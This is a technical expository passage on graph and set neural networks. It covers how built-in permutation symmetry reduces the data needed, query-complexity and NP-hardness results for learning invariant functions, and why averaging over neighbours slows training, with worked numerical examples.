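| With cycle counts as features | at most $\lceil s/2\rceil\log(r+1)$ | at most 8.0 |
| With an extra node for each cycle | of order $\log(sr)$ | depends on the constant |

Cycle counts help because they show which neighbours lie on the cycle, so messages only need to travel halfway round from each side. In the experiments, networks designed around cycles did better, and average precision tended to fall as complexity rose. The same networks did better on ZINC, a collection of molecules in which rings are important. 1-WL already distinguishes more than 99.99% of the molecules in the full collection, so Kemper and colleagues attribute the improvement to easier access to the rings rather than to telling more molecules apart. Xu and colleagues draw the same distinction between being able to represent an algorithm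 and having its steps built in.

The measure does not show which kind of error a lost message causes. A network that fails to carry information over five edges may have a high training error, or it may fit the training graphs by other means and fail on new ones. The definition includes neither a training procedure nor a number of examples, so a complexity of 7 does not correspond to any particular accuracy. Kemper and colleagues therefore advise against using single values to decide whether a network can solve a task, and recommend comparisons that change only one thing, such as depth, distance or architecture.

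## How building in symmetry reduces the data needed

If the target is permutation invariant, building that invariance into a network reduces the number of examples needed, sometimes by a very large factor, without reducing accuracy.

### Averaging over reorderings

Averaging a function $f$ over all reorderings of its input gives an invariant function $\bar f$. Write $f^\perp=f-\bar f$ for the remainder. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, proved that for an invariant target

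$$R(f)-R(\bar f)=\mathbb E\big[f^\perp(X)^2\big].$$

Here $R$ is the mean squared test error, the label noise has mean zero and is independent of the input, and all orderings of an input are equally likely. The difference between the target and $\bar f$ is invariant, while $f^\perp$ averages to zero over the orderings of any input. Their product therefore averages to zero, and the error of $f$ is the error of $\bar f$ plus the average of $(f^\perp)^2$.

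Suppose the target is the average of two independent inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a trained model computes $0.7x_1+0.3x_2$. Averaging the model's output over both orders of the inputs gives $0.5x_1+0.5x_2$, which equals the target. This removes the term $0.2x_1-0.2x_2$, which contributed $0.04+0.04=0.08$ to the mean squared test error.

The same holds for the best function in a class, so if the class contains $\bar f$ whenever it contains $f$, restricting it to invariant functions leaves the approximation error unchanged. The restriction removes the remainders $f - \bar f$, which could fit noise in the training labels but no part of the target, so the benefit is a lower estimation error.

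The 1-WL limit on message passing is a further restriction, beyond permutation invariance, and it can cost accuracy.

### Counting classes among 1,024 inputs

There are 1,024 strings of ten bits. If order does not matter, only the number of ones counts, which leaves 11 classes. There are also 1,024 labelled graphs on five nodes, because each of the ten possible edges is either present or absent. Ignoring the numbering of the nodes leaves 34 classes.

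Suppose a learner memorises the label of each class it has seen and cannot infer the labels of the others. If it can choose its examples, it needs 1,024 without symmetry, but with it only 11 for strings and 34 for graphs. Random examples are less efficient because the classes differ in size. Kiani, Le and colleagues (2024) note in *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* that the probability of a class is its share of all the inputs, though their paper is mainly about the computational difficulty that remains despite symmetry.

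| | No symmetry | Strings | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 1,024 | 11 | 34 |
| Average number of random examples until every class has appeared | 7,700 | 1,540 | 1,560 |
| Inputs in unseen classes after 100 examples | 90.7% | 1.0% | 6.3% |

The second row is almost the same for strings and graphs because both have two classes with a single member. These are ten zeros and ten ones for strings, and the graph with no edges and the graph with all ten edges for graphs. Seeing both takes 1,536 examples on average. Rare classes hardly affect the test error, so the last row is a better measure of the benefit.

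The five nodes can be numbered in 120 ways, but symmetry reduces the number of graphs only by a factor of 30, because different numberings of a symmetric graph often give the same labelled graph. This effect is smaller for larger graphs. The 35 trillion labelled graphs on ten nodes fall into 12,005,168 classes, a reduction by a factor of 2.9 million, compared with 3.6 million numberings. A network that uses arbitrary node identifiers loses the benefit of this reduction.

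### Linear regression

Elesedy and Zaidi also calculated the gain exactly for least-squares regression with $d$ independent Gaussian inputs and $n>d+1$ examples. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, averaging the fitted function lowers the expected test error by

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\dim A}{n-d-1},$$

where $A$ is the space of linear functions that average to zero. For permutations its dimension is $d-1$, because the only invariant linear functions are multiples of the sum of the inputs.

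With 10 inputs and 50 examples, building in permutation symmetry reduces the error above the noise level from $10\sigma^2/39$ to $\sigma^2/39$. Ordinary least squares would need 401 examples to do as well. The gain does not depend directly on the number of permutations. Cyclic shifts give only ten reorderings of the inputs, but they leave the same linear functions invariant as all 3.6 million permutations do, so the gain is the same.

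These results show that least squares does not find an invariant function by itself here, because it also fits the noise. When $n$ is close to $d$, its error becomes unbounded, and so does the gain from building in invariance. A comparison of VC dimensions could not establish this, because a smaller VC dimension only improves a worst-case guarantee and leaves open whether ordinary training would find invariant functions anyway.

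### When the gain approaches the size of the group

Kernel ridge regression extends the analysis to nonlinear functions. It predicts from a weighted sum of similarities $k(x,x_i)$ to the training inputs, with a penalty of strength $\rho$ on complicated functions. Very wide neural networks behave like this in some regimes. Elesedy (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods*, proved that averaging its predictions lowers the expected test error by at least

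$$\frac{\sigma^2\dim_{\mathrm{eff}}}{(\sqrt n\,M+\rho/\sqrt n)^2}.$$

Here $M$ is the largest value of $k(x,x)$, and $\dim_{\mathrm{eff}}$ measures the size of the kernel's non-invariant part. The gain is therefore positive whenever the labels are noisy and the kernel is not already invariant.

Averaging the kernel itself over reorderings, before training, can save much more data. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021) proved in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* that the ordinary and averaged kernels have the same approximation error for an invariant target. In their bounds, the averaged kernel with $n$ examples does as well as the ordinary one with $n/\nu$ examples. Here $\nu$ is essentially the share of high-degree polynomials that are invariant, and the relevant degree rises with $n$.

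Polynomials in three numbers show how this share changes. Three numbers have $3!=6$ orders.

| Degree | Independent polynomials | Invariant ones | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 66 | 14 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 5,151 | 884 | 5.8 |

The ratio approaches 6, the size of the group. In general, the gain approaches the number of permutations in the group only as the number of examples grows. This happens slowly for the group of all permutations, because swapping just two inputs leaves many polynomials unchanged, and much faster for circular shifts, which move every input.

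Even a $d!$-fold gain in sample size may reduce the error only moderately. If the target is Lipschitz but not otherwise smooth, the error bound falls like $n^{-2/(d+1)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. With ten inputs, multiplying $n$ by $10!$ (about 3.6 million) divides the bound by only about 16.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, extended these results to many other input spaces and to infinite groups such as rotations. For a target with $s$ derivatives, the error is at most proportional to

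$$\Big(\frac{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal M/G)}{n}\Big)^{s/(s+d/2)}.$$

Here $\mathcal M/G$ is the input space after merging all inputs that the symmetry group $G$ maps to one another, and $d$ is now the dimension of this merged space. For sets of $m$ elements or weighted graphs on $m$ nodes, merging divides the volume by $m!$, which has the same effect as multiplying $n$ by $m!$. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also proved that no other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

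Building in rotation and translation symmetry also improves the exponent, because it lowers the dimension. For a cloud of ten points in space, the dimension falls from 30 to 24. With $s=30$, the exponent rises from 0.67 to 0.71.

All these rates are for a fixed number of inputs $d$ as $n$ grows. *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) lets both grow together. For cyclic shifts of the inputs, an ordinary kernel needs more than about $d^\ell$ examples to learn an invariant polynomial of degree $\ell$, while the averaged kernel needs more than about $d^{\ell-1}$. For a cubic polynomial in 30 inputs, these thresholds are of order 27,000 and 900. The saving is also only a factor of $d$ for continuous shifts of a signal, even though there are infinitely many such shifts. The theorem does not cover the group of all permutations.

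In the setting of Mei and colleagues, averaging the predictions of an ordinary kernel after training hardly helps. The kernel learns the low-degree part of the target almost perfectly but almost none of the rest, and averaging cannot supply the missing part. In the linear example, averaging removed nine tenths of the error because that error came from fitting noise.

Training an ordinary kernel on every reordering of every example gives exactly the same predictor as averaging the kernel over reorderings. Neither is practical for all $2.4\times10^{18}$ permutations of 20 elements. Deep Sets avoids this computation because its sum is invariant by construction.

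### Symmetry that holds only approximately

Renumbering the atoms of a molecule is an exact symmetry, so enforcing it adds no error. Symmetry may be only approximate when nodes have fixed identities, like the sensors in a road network. Swapping two sensors' readings produces a different traffic pattern, and the correct predictions for those sensors may not swap in the same way.

Huang, Levie and Villar (2023), in *Approximately Equivariant Graph Networks*, treat the choice of symmetry group as a trade-off between bias and variance. Consider linear regression that predicts one number per node from one number per node, on a fixed graph with $N$ nodes. Let $\Theta$ be the true weight matrix and $\Theta_G$ its average over a group $G$ of permutations. With Gaussian inputs of variance 1 and $n>N+1$ examples, their formula implies that the averaged least-squares fit has an expected error above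 the noise level of

$$\underbrace{\|\Theta-\Theta_G\|^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\sigma^2\,\frac{p_G}{n-N-1}}_{\text{variance}},$$

where $p_G$ is the number of free weights that the symmetry leaves. A larger group leaves fewer free weights, which lowers the variance, but it may force different weights to be equal, which adds bias.

In this example, ten nodes form two clusters of five, and the correct output at each node is its own input times a weight. The weights are 1.08, 1.08, 1.10, 1.12 and 1.12 in one cluster and 0.88, 0.88, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.92 in the other. Without symmetry there are 100 free weights. Treating the nodes within each cluster as interchangeable leaves 6, and treating all ten nodes as interchangeable leaves 2. The table gives the total error over the ten nodes for $\sigma^2=1$.

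| Examples | No symmetry | Within clusters | All nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 10 | 0.603 | 0.303 |
| 111 | 1 | 0.063 | 0.123 |
| 1,011 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.105 |
| 100,011 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.103 |

None of these symmetries is exact, but imposing one gives a lower error until the data set is very large. The best symmetry group to impose becomes smaller as the data set grows, because more data reduces the variance but not the bias.

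Huang and colleagues constructed intermediate groups by clustering the graph's nodes. They tested different groups on filling in missing parts of images, predicting traffic and estimating human poses. The best group was larger than the group of the graph's exact symmetries but smaller than the group of all permutations.

Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, study the same trade-off for general classes of functions. For each transformation, they measure the largest change it causes in a model's loss. A symmetry is approximate if this change is small for every transformation, and partial if it is small only for some. Rotation is a partial symmetry of handwritten digits, for example, because a slight rotation leaves a 6 recognisable but half a turn makes it a 9. They relate the model's departure from symmetry to the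 data's and derive conditions under which the model's departure is optimal. Their bounds apply much more widely than the least-squares formula but are less precise, because they cover the worst function in a class.

A network can also be trained to be approximately symmetric. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, tried this with networks that predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms. Rotating a molecule should leave the energy unchanged and rotate the forces with it. They added a loss term computed on five randomly rotated copies of every training molecule, which multiplied the computation per example by six. The error still fell at the same rate as computation $C$ increased, roughly as $C^{-0.14}$, so at equal total computation the sixfold increase per example makes the error about 29% higher than without the extra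 term.

### Symmetry with more data and computation

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that building rotational symmetry into the architecture matters more at larger scale, contrary to the common view that it matters less because a flexible network can learn the symmetry from enough data. They trained four kinds of message-passing network on up to 34 million examples and fitted a power law $C^{-\gamma}$ to the error. All four already respect permutations of the atoms, so the comparison concerns only rotations.

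| Network | Treatment of rotations | $\gamma$ | Computation needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | not built in | 0.142 | 132 times as much |
| EGNN | built in, using vectors | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | built in, using distances and angles | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | built in, using higher-order geometric features | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

The advantage of the last three networks over plain message passing therefore grows with computation. The exponents improved in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of the number of operations, even though symmetric networks often use hardware less efficiently.

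Symmetry alone cannot explain most of these differences. The last three networks all respect rotations, but their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403, while going from plain message passing to EGNN changes the exponent by only 0.031. The richer geometric features also increase expressive power, and the networks differ in other ways. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out that rotations have only three dimensions, while the input has about three per atom, so the reduction in dimension seems too small to explain such a large change in the exponent.

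Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared transformers with and without built-in symmetry on predicting how rigid bodies interact. The symmetric networks needed less data, but training the others for enough passes on transformed copies of the examples closed this gap. When computation was limited rather than data, the symmetric networks performed better at every budget tested.

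Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also trained on 1% of their data for 100 passes. Without rotated copies, plain message passing eventually overfitted. With them, it returned to its earlier exponent of about 0.14, but eSEN's lead kept growing. They also found that larger models helped symmetric networks more, and note that Brehmer and colleagues found the reverse. The tasks and architectures differ, so it is unclear whether the advantage of symmetry generally grows with scale. In both studies, though, symmetric networks made better use of a given amount of computation.

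## Function classes that gradient methods cannot learn efficiently

Symmetry reduces the number of examples a learner needs, but the learner must also find the right function from those examples in a reasonable time. Suppose each input is a string of 100 random bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones in a hidden set of positions is odd. There are $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) possible sets. A random example rules out each wrong set with probability 1/2, so after 120 examples the chance that any wrong set remains is about one in a million.

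So 120 examples are enough data, but no computer could check $10^{30}$ sets one by one. Gaussian elimination finds the answer in about a million steps by treating each example as a linear equation in which 1 + 1 = 0. Gradient descent works with averages over many examples, and these averages contain almost no information about the hidden positions.

### Statistical queries

The statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, describes learners that see only averages. The learner chooses a tolerance $\tau$ and a function $q(x,y)$ of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives some number within $\tau$ of the true average $\mathbb E[q(x,y)]$. Averaging over roughly $1/\tau^2$ examples gives such an answer, so a tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to about 10,000 examples. *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (2025) calls a class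 hard if, for some function in it, every learner needs either a number of queries or a $1/\tau$ that grows faster than any polynomial in the problem size.

A correlational statistical query is more restricted. The learner chooses only a function $q(x)$ and receives an approximation of $\mathbb E[q(x)\,y]$. These queries are enough for gradient descent on the squared loss. For a network $N_\theta$ with weights $\theta$,

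$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\tfrac12(y-N_\theta(x))^2\big]=\mathbb E\big[N_\theta(x)\nabla_\theta N_\theta(x)\big]-\mathbb E\big[y\,\nabla_\theta N_\theta(x)\big].$$

The first term does not involve the labels, and the second, after scaling, is one correlational query per weight. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) therefore counts $T$ steps with $p$ weights as $pT$ queries, each with a tolerance of about $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ examples.

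If the labels are only +1 and −1, the two kinds of query are equally powerful, because any $q(x,y)$ is the sum of a part that does not depend on the label and a part proportional to it. With real-valued labels, general queries can do more, for instance by squaring the label.

Theorists use this restricted model partly because they cannot yet prove such results for all algorithms. Kiani and colleagues point out that proving unconditionally that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn neural networks would also prove P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions have no efficient algorithm.

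### Parities of degree counts

Kiani and colleagues asked whether building in symmetry makes networks easy to learn, and proved that it does not. Their main example for graphs uses the number $c_j(A)$ of nodes with $j$ outgoing edges in a graph $A$. For a set $S$ of degrees and a bit $b$, the target is

$$g_{S,b}(A)=b+\sum_{j\in S}c_j(A)\mod 2.$$

With $S=\{1\}$ and $b=0$, the function computes whether the number of nodes of degree 1 is odd. A four-node path has two such nodes, so the number is even, while a four-node star has three, so it is odd.

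A graph network with one round of message passing can compute this. Each node adds up its neighbours' constant features to get its degree $d_v$. The readout then computes the sums $H_t=\sum_v\mathrm{ReLU}(d_v-t)$ for different thresholds $t$ and combines them to get $c_1=H_0-2H_1+H_2$.

| Graph | Degrees | $H_0$ | $H_1$ | $H_2$ | $c_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
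| Star | 1, 1, 1, 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A second layer computes the parity with the zigzag function

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)-\dots,$$

which is 2 − 2 = 0 at $x=2$ and 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 at $x=3$. For graphs of $n$ nodes, both layers need only $n+1$ units. The message-passing layer is the same for every $S$ and $b$, so the difficulty lies entirely in learning the small feedforward network after the readout.

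To see why queries reveal so little, write the labels as ±1 and choose $S$ and $b$ at random. If two graphs differ in the parity of at least one degree count, their labels are independent coin flips. Let $\eta$ be the probability that two random graphs agree in all these parities. For any query $q$, the average over the functions $f$ in the family satisfies

$$\mathbb E_f\Big[\big(\mathbb E_A[q(A)f(A)]\big)^2\Big]\le\eta,$$

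because only pairs of graphs with the same parities contribute. At most a fraction $\eta/\tau^2$ of the functions can therefore have a true answer further than $\tau$ from zero. For all the others, 0 is a permitted answer, so each query may eliminate only that small fraction. The resulting lower bound is $\tau^2/(2\eta)$ queries. If 60 parities behaved like independent coin flips, $\eta$ would be at most $2^{-60}$, and a learner with a tolerance of 0.01 would need at least 58 trillion queries.

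Kiani and colleagues bound $\eta$ for random directed graphs in which each possible edge is present with probability 1/2. Most nodes then have close to $n/2$ outgoing edges. Nearly $\sqrt n$ of the degree counts in that range have almost independent parities, so the number of queries grows exponentially in $n^p$ for any $p$ below 1/2, which is slower than $2^n$ but faster than any polynomial. Directed graphs matter because an undirected graph always has an even number of nodes with odd degree, which makes some of the functions constant.

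### Training networks on degree parities

Kiani and colleagues trained a graph network on these functions with 15-node graphs, 225 training examples and a random set of seven degrees. The network had three graph convolution layers with 32 channels, followed by a feedforward network of width 64. It failed to fit even the training data. Results were similar with a single convolution layer, and with three optimisers at learning rates from a tenth to ten times their defaults.

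Lack of data cannot explain this failure. For 15 nodes, the family contains only $2^{17}=131{,}072$ functions, so by a standard bound for finite classes, any of them that fits all 225 labels has a test error below 7% with 95% confidence. A program could test all of them on the 225 graphs almost instantly. If the convolution layers pass on neighbour counts as in the construction above, suitable weights exist too, and the failure is optimisation error.

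However, the theorem does not predict the failure at this size. The 15-node graphs have at most $2^{15}$ patterns of parities, so $\eta$ is at least $2^{-15}$. With a tolerance of $1/\sqrt{225}$, the lower bound is at most 73 queries. One gradient step for a network with more than 4,000 weights uses thousands. The experiment is therefore separate evidence that parities are hard to train on, rather than a test of the exponential bound.

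In a parallel experiment on functions invariant under cyclic shifts, a convolutional network fitted its 500 training examples but failed on new ones. Query lower bounds are compatible with both outcomes because they concern the error on the whole distribution, not how that error divides into training error and generalisation gap.

### Hidden planes in the node features

Learning can also be hard when the graph is fixed and only the node features vary. Kiani and colleagues construct hard functions for graphs whose nodes each have $d$ independent Gaussian features. Each function adds up the neighbours' features, projects the result onto a hidden plane and applies $2k$ ReLU units. The units' weight vectors point in evenly spaced directions around the plane, and their output weights alternate between +1 and −1, which cancels every component of low degree.

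If the overlap between two hidden planes is at most $s$, the correlation between their functions is at most $s^k$. For $s=0.1$ and $k=10$ this is $10^{-10}$, and detecting such a correlation would take about $10^{20}$ examples. In high dimensions one can choose exponentially many planes with small overlaps. Whatever the number of nodes, a correlational learner therefore needs either a number of queries exponential in a power of $d$ or a tolerance of roughly $d^{-ck}$ for some constant $c$.

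Unlike the result for degree parities, this one does not extend to general queries. Kiani and colleagues recall a trick by Vempala and Wilmes for finite families of real-valued functions that almost never take the same value at the same input. It works by numbering the functions and defining $q(x,y)$ as the number, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, of the function that gives $y$ at $x$. The average of $q$ is then the target's scaled number, and a few further queries identify the target exactly. Evaluating $q$ may require a search through the whole family, but complexity in this model is measured only by the number of queries.

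### Sets compared with graphs

For functions of bits, symmetry helps far more with sets than with graphs. The same lower bound $\tau^2/(2\eta)$ applies to the class of all yes-or-no functions that are invariant under a given group, where $\eta$ is now the probability that two random inputs are equivalent under the group.

Two random 100-bit strings have the same number of ones with probability 0.056, so the bound is below nine queries even for $\tau=1$. For $n$-bit strings, the bound grows only like $\sqrt n$. A learner can succeed with about $\sqrt n$ queries by asking for the average label at each likely number of ones.

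A directed graph on ten nodes, with loops allowed, also consists of 100 bits. But at most $10!$ labelled graphs are equivalent to any given one, so $\eta$ is at most $10!/2^{100}$. For $\tau=0.01$, a learner needs at least $1.7\times10^{19}$ queries. Most of these invariant functions are too complicated for any small network to compute, so the result for degree parities is more informative.

Functions on sets of bits are easy to learn because such sets fall into so few classes, but this advantage disappears when the elements are real numbers. Kiani and colleagues consider networks that sort the elements by absolute value and then apply a parity-like function to the elements in about $\log n$ hidden positions. Flipping the sign of an element leaves the order unchanged but reverses the sign of the output if the element is in a hidden position. The product of two such functions with different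 sets of hidden positions therefore averages to zero. With 1,000 elements and ten hidden positions, the function needs 1,024 ReLU units, and there are $2.6\times10^{23}$ possible choices of positions. Learning the function takes a number of correlational queries that grows faster than any polynomial in $n$, unless the query tolerance shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial.

### Sparse invariant polynomials

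Some invariant functions are hard for gradient descent on the squared loss but easy for another efficient algorithm. For example, suppose a cloud has 100 numbered points with independent Gaussian coordinates. Rotating the cloud about the origin does not change any point's squared distance from the origin. Let $u_i$ be the squared distance of point $i$, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and let the target be $y=u_3u_7u_9$.

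The average of $y\,u_i$ is 0 for every $i$, and so is the average of $y\,u_iu_j$ for every pair. Only the correct triple correlates with $y$, and there are 161,700 triples to try. Squaring the label makes the search much easier. The average of $y^2u_i^2$ is 7 for $i \in \{3, 7, 9\}$ and 1 for every other $i$, so one query per point is enough to find all three.

The Growing-Basis algorithm of Andoni and colleagues extends this idea to sums of several products. It uses the squared labels to build up one product, estimates that product's coefficient, subtracts the resulting term and repeats. Kiani and colleagues adapted the algorithm to polynomials in $r$ independent invariants. For polynomials of degree $d$ with $k$ terms, correlational learners need on the order of $r^d$ queries, while Growing-Basis needs a number proportional to $kr$, with a constant that depends only on $d$.

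The examples that establish this separation involve rotations and sign changes rather than permutations. Kiani and colleagues also suggest the power sums of a set of complex numbers of absolute value 1 as permutation-invariant building blocks, but the theorem requires these to be statistically independent, and they are not. For example, when the set has one element, the second power sum is the square of the first. They acknowledge that the power sums give no meaningful separation anyway.

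The weakness depends on the loss as well as on gradient descent. Training a network to predict $y^2$ would estimate the kind of averages that reveal the three points. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) notes that transforming the labels allows an algorithm to learn polynomials in a fixed number of directions from roughly $d$ examples in $d$ dimensions. But if the number of directions grows with $d$, even general statistical queries can require an arbitrarily high power of $d$.

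### Fitting a given architecture

Kiani and colleagues also proved a hardness result for all algorithms, not only those that use queries. Given a set of labelled graphs, it is NP-hard to decide whether a certain one-layer graph network can classify a specified fraction of them correctly, so no polynomial-time algorithm can decide this in every case unless P = NP.

The proof starts from a known hard problem about bit strings, deciding whether some hyperplane classifies a given fraction of them correctly. It turns each string into a graph with a separate clique of $k$ nodes, with loops, for each bit $k$ that is 1. For example, the string 101 becomes a single node with a loop, a triangle with loops and two isolated nodes. Every node has the feature −1, and the isolated nodes contribute nothing because ReLU turns −1 into 0. On these graphs the network's output is a linear function of the bits,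 and suitable weights produce any linear function. Finding the best weights is therefore as hard as finding the best hyperplane.

If some hyperplane classifies all the strings correctly, linear programming finds one efficiently, so the problem is hard only when errors are unavoidable. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved that training ordinary two-layer networks is also NP-hard, even for inputs with two coordinates. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020) stresses that such results describe the worst case and do not contradict the fact that much larger networks fit data easily. In the clique construction, extra width alone would not help, because the output stays linear in the bits. The network would need another nonlinear layer after the readout.

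None of these results depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT with $n$ variables requires time $2^{cn}$ for some $c>0$. An algorithm from OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the algorithm, which takes time $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ up to a polynomial factor. This is more than polynomial, so it does not settle whether P = NP. The query bounds require no unproved assumption.

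The same algorithm refutes the strong form of the hypothesis, on which some other lower bounds for training depend. Backurs, Indyk and Schmidt (2017) used the strong form in *On the Fine-Grained Complexity of Empirical Risk Minimization* to argue that training the last layer of a network to high accuracy, or computing the gradient of the training loss, takes roughly quadratic time. Those conclusions may still be true, but they need a different justification.

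### From query bounds to actual training

Gaussian elimination learns degree parities as easily as ordinary ones. Each graph gives a linear equation for the unknown set $S$ and bit $b$. For example, the star gives $s_1+s_3+b=y$, where $s_j$ is 1 if $S$ contains $j$. The method uses the exact values of individual examples, which statistical queries do not allow, and a few wrong labels are enough to make the equations inconsistent.

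Stochastic gradient descent also uses individual examples, so it is not strictly a statistical query algorithm. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) shows that its power depends on how precisely it computes gradients relative to the batch size. It can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples if the precision is fine enough, but can do no more than statistical queries allow if the precision is too coarse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the bounds as applying most directly to gradient descent on the whole distribution with added noise.

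Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, call the formal link between the statistical query model and stochastic gradient descent "tenuous". The model allows worst-case errors in the answers to queries, whereas sampling errors are random. They cite earlier work in which stochastic gradient descent learned parities, though only with a highly artificial network. They also prove, without using the query model, that ordinary stochastic gradient descent on two-layer networks cannot learn certain periodic functions from polynomially many examples. The gradients contain so little signal that the weights move almost like a random walk. Their theorem does not cover the graph networks of Kiani and colleagues, but it makes it less likely that the hardness of parities is only an artefact of the query model.

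Functions can be hard to learn even without bad local minima. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) study tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs by multiplication along the branches of a tree and can represent every parity. They prove that any local minimum satisfying a minimum-norm condition on the weights is global. Parities are still hard for gradient descent to learn, and Furman and colleagues suggest that the cause is saddle points around which the loss is extremely flat.

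A more serious limitation is that these worst-case results guarantee only that some functions in the family are hard to learn. Others are trivial, such as the constant function with $S$ empty. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* shows how to extend a bound to a single fixed target when training treats all transformed versions of that target alike, as it does for rotations when a fully connected network starts with Gaussian weights. The argument does not apply to degree parities because no such symmetry relates the different sets of degrees.

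The hard targets are also unlike most properties people want to predict. Adding one outgoing edge to a node changes its degree from $j$ to $j+1$, which reverses the label whenever $S$ contains exactly one of the two. For a random $S$ this happens half the time, so nearly identical graphs often have opposite labels. In molecules, where an atom rarely has more than four neighbours, only five degree counts matter and the family shrinks to 64 functions. Parities of more detailed counts might still be hard on molecules, but the theorem does not cover them.

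Kiani and colleagues conclude that guarantees of efficient learning need assumptions beyond symmetry and a small network. Smoothness is one such assumption. *Learning with Exact Invariances in Polynomial Time* (Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for kernel regression that makes exactly invariant predictions without averaging over the whole group. The algorithm needs access to geometric information about the input space, and its guaranteed error matches that of ordinary kernel regression rather than the lower error that symmetry makes possible. *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (2026) notes that there is still no systematic account of how much computation invariance requires, even for regression.

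## What makes graph and set networks slow or hard to train

The hardness theorems for gradient methods concern specially constructed targets, but graph networks can also train slowly, or stop improving at a high loss, on ordinary data. Repeated averaging over neighbours is one of the main reasons.

### A convergence theorem for linear networks

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization of Graph Neural Networks*, proved that gradient flow can reach the lowest possible training loss on linear graph networks, the same kind for which Franks and colleagues studied the margin. If each column of $X$ holds the features of one node, the predictions of a network with $H$ layers are

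$$\hat Y=WB\,XS^H,\qquad B=B_H\cdots B_1.$$

The aggregation matrix $S$ combines each node's features with those of its neighbours, and training changes the weight matrices $W$ and $B_1,\dots,B_H$. The loss $L$ is the sum of the squared errors on the nodes with labels $Y$. The network is linear in the features, but the loss is not convex because the network multiplies the weight matrices together. For example, if they all start at zero, every gradient is zero and training never changes them.

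After training for time $t$,

$$L(t)-L^*\le\big(L(0)-L^*\big)\,e^{-4\lambda\sigma^2t},$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest loss the network allows, so the left side is the optimisation error. The factor $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of the labelled nodes' columns in $XS^H$. When there are more labelled nodes than features, it is close to zero if some combination of the features nearly disappears after aggregation. The factor $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue that $B^\top B$ has had at any time up to $t$. It is close to zero if the weights nearly erase some combination of the features.

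The bound follows from the gradient for $W$ alone, which is $2(\hat Y-Y)(BXS^H)^\top$. Gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate of at least the squared length of this matrix. Multiplying the errors by the aggregated features gives a matrix whose squared length is at least $\sigma^2$ times that of the part of the errors that training can remove. Multiplying by $B^\top$ then multiplies the squared length by at least $\lambda$. The loss therefore falls at a rate of at least $4\lambda\sigma^2$ times the optimisation error, so the error decays exponentially. Halving it takes at most $0.173/(\lambda\sigma^2)$ units of time.

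The guarantee requires both factors to stay above zero and the hidden layers to be at least as wide as the input. Xu and colleagues checked this on Cora and Citeseer, two networks of scientific papers linked by citations. They tested GIN and the graph convolutional network (GCN), which takes a degree-weighted average over each node and its neighbours. Both factors were positive in every setting, and $\lambda$ stayed positive until training converged. GIN had the larger factors on Cora and trained faster. ReLU networks reached nearly zero training loss at about the same rate as the linear ones, although the theorem does not cover them.

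### How averaging slows training

Suppose each node of a six-node ring has two features, and each layer averages a node's features with those of its two neighbours. The first feature is 1 at every node, and the second takes the values 1, 1/2, −1/2, −1, −1/2 and 1/2 around the ring. Averaging leaves the first feature unchanged and multiplies the second by 2/3. If all the nodes have labels, then $\sigma^2=3\,(4/9)^H$ after $H$ layers, which is 1.33 for one layer and 0.0046 for eight. For the same $\lambda$, the guaranteed rate is 292 times slower with eight layers than with one.

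If the label equals the second feature, a network of any depth can predict it with zero approximation error by multiplying the averaged feature by $(3/2)^H$. The extra layers therefore affect only how long training takes to find the right weights.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless found that deeper networks trained faster. Their explanation uses the exact speed of gradient flow, which is the sum of the squared gradients over all the weight matrices:

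$$\frac{dL}{dt}=-\sum_i\Big\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_i}\Big\|^2.$$

Each extra layer adds a weight matrix and therefore another term. Skip connections, which here pass every layer's output directly to the final prediction, add further terms and preserve the features from before the averaging. The comparison assumes that the contributions of different layers do not cancel too much.

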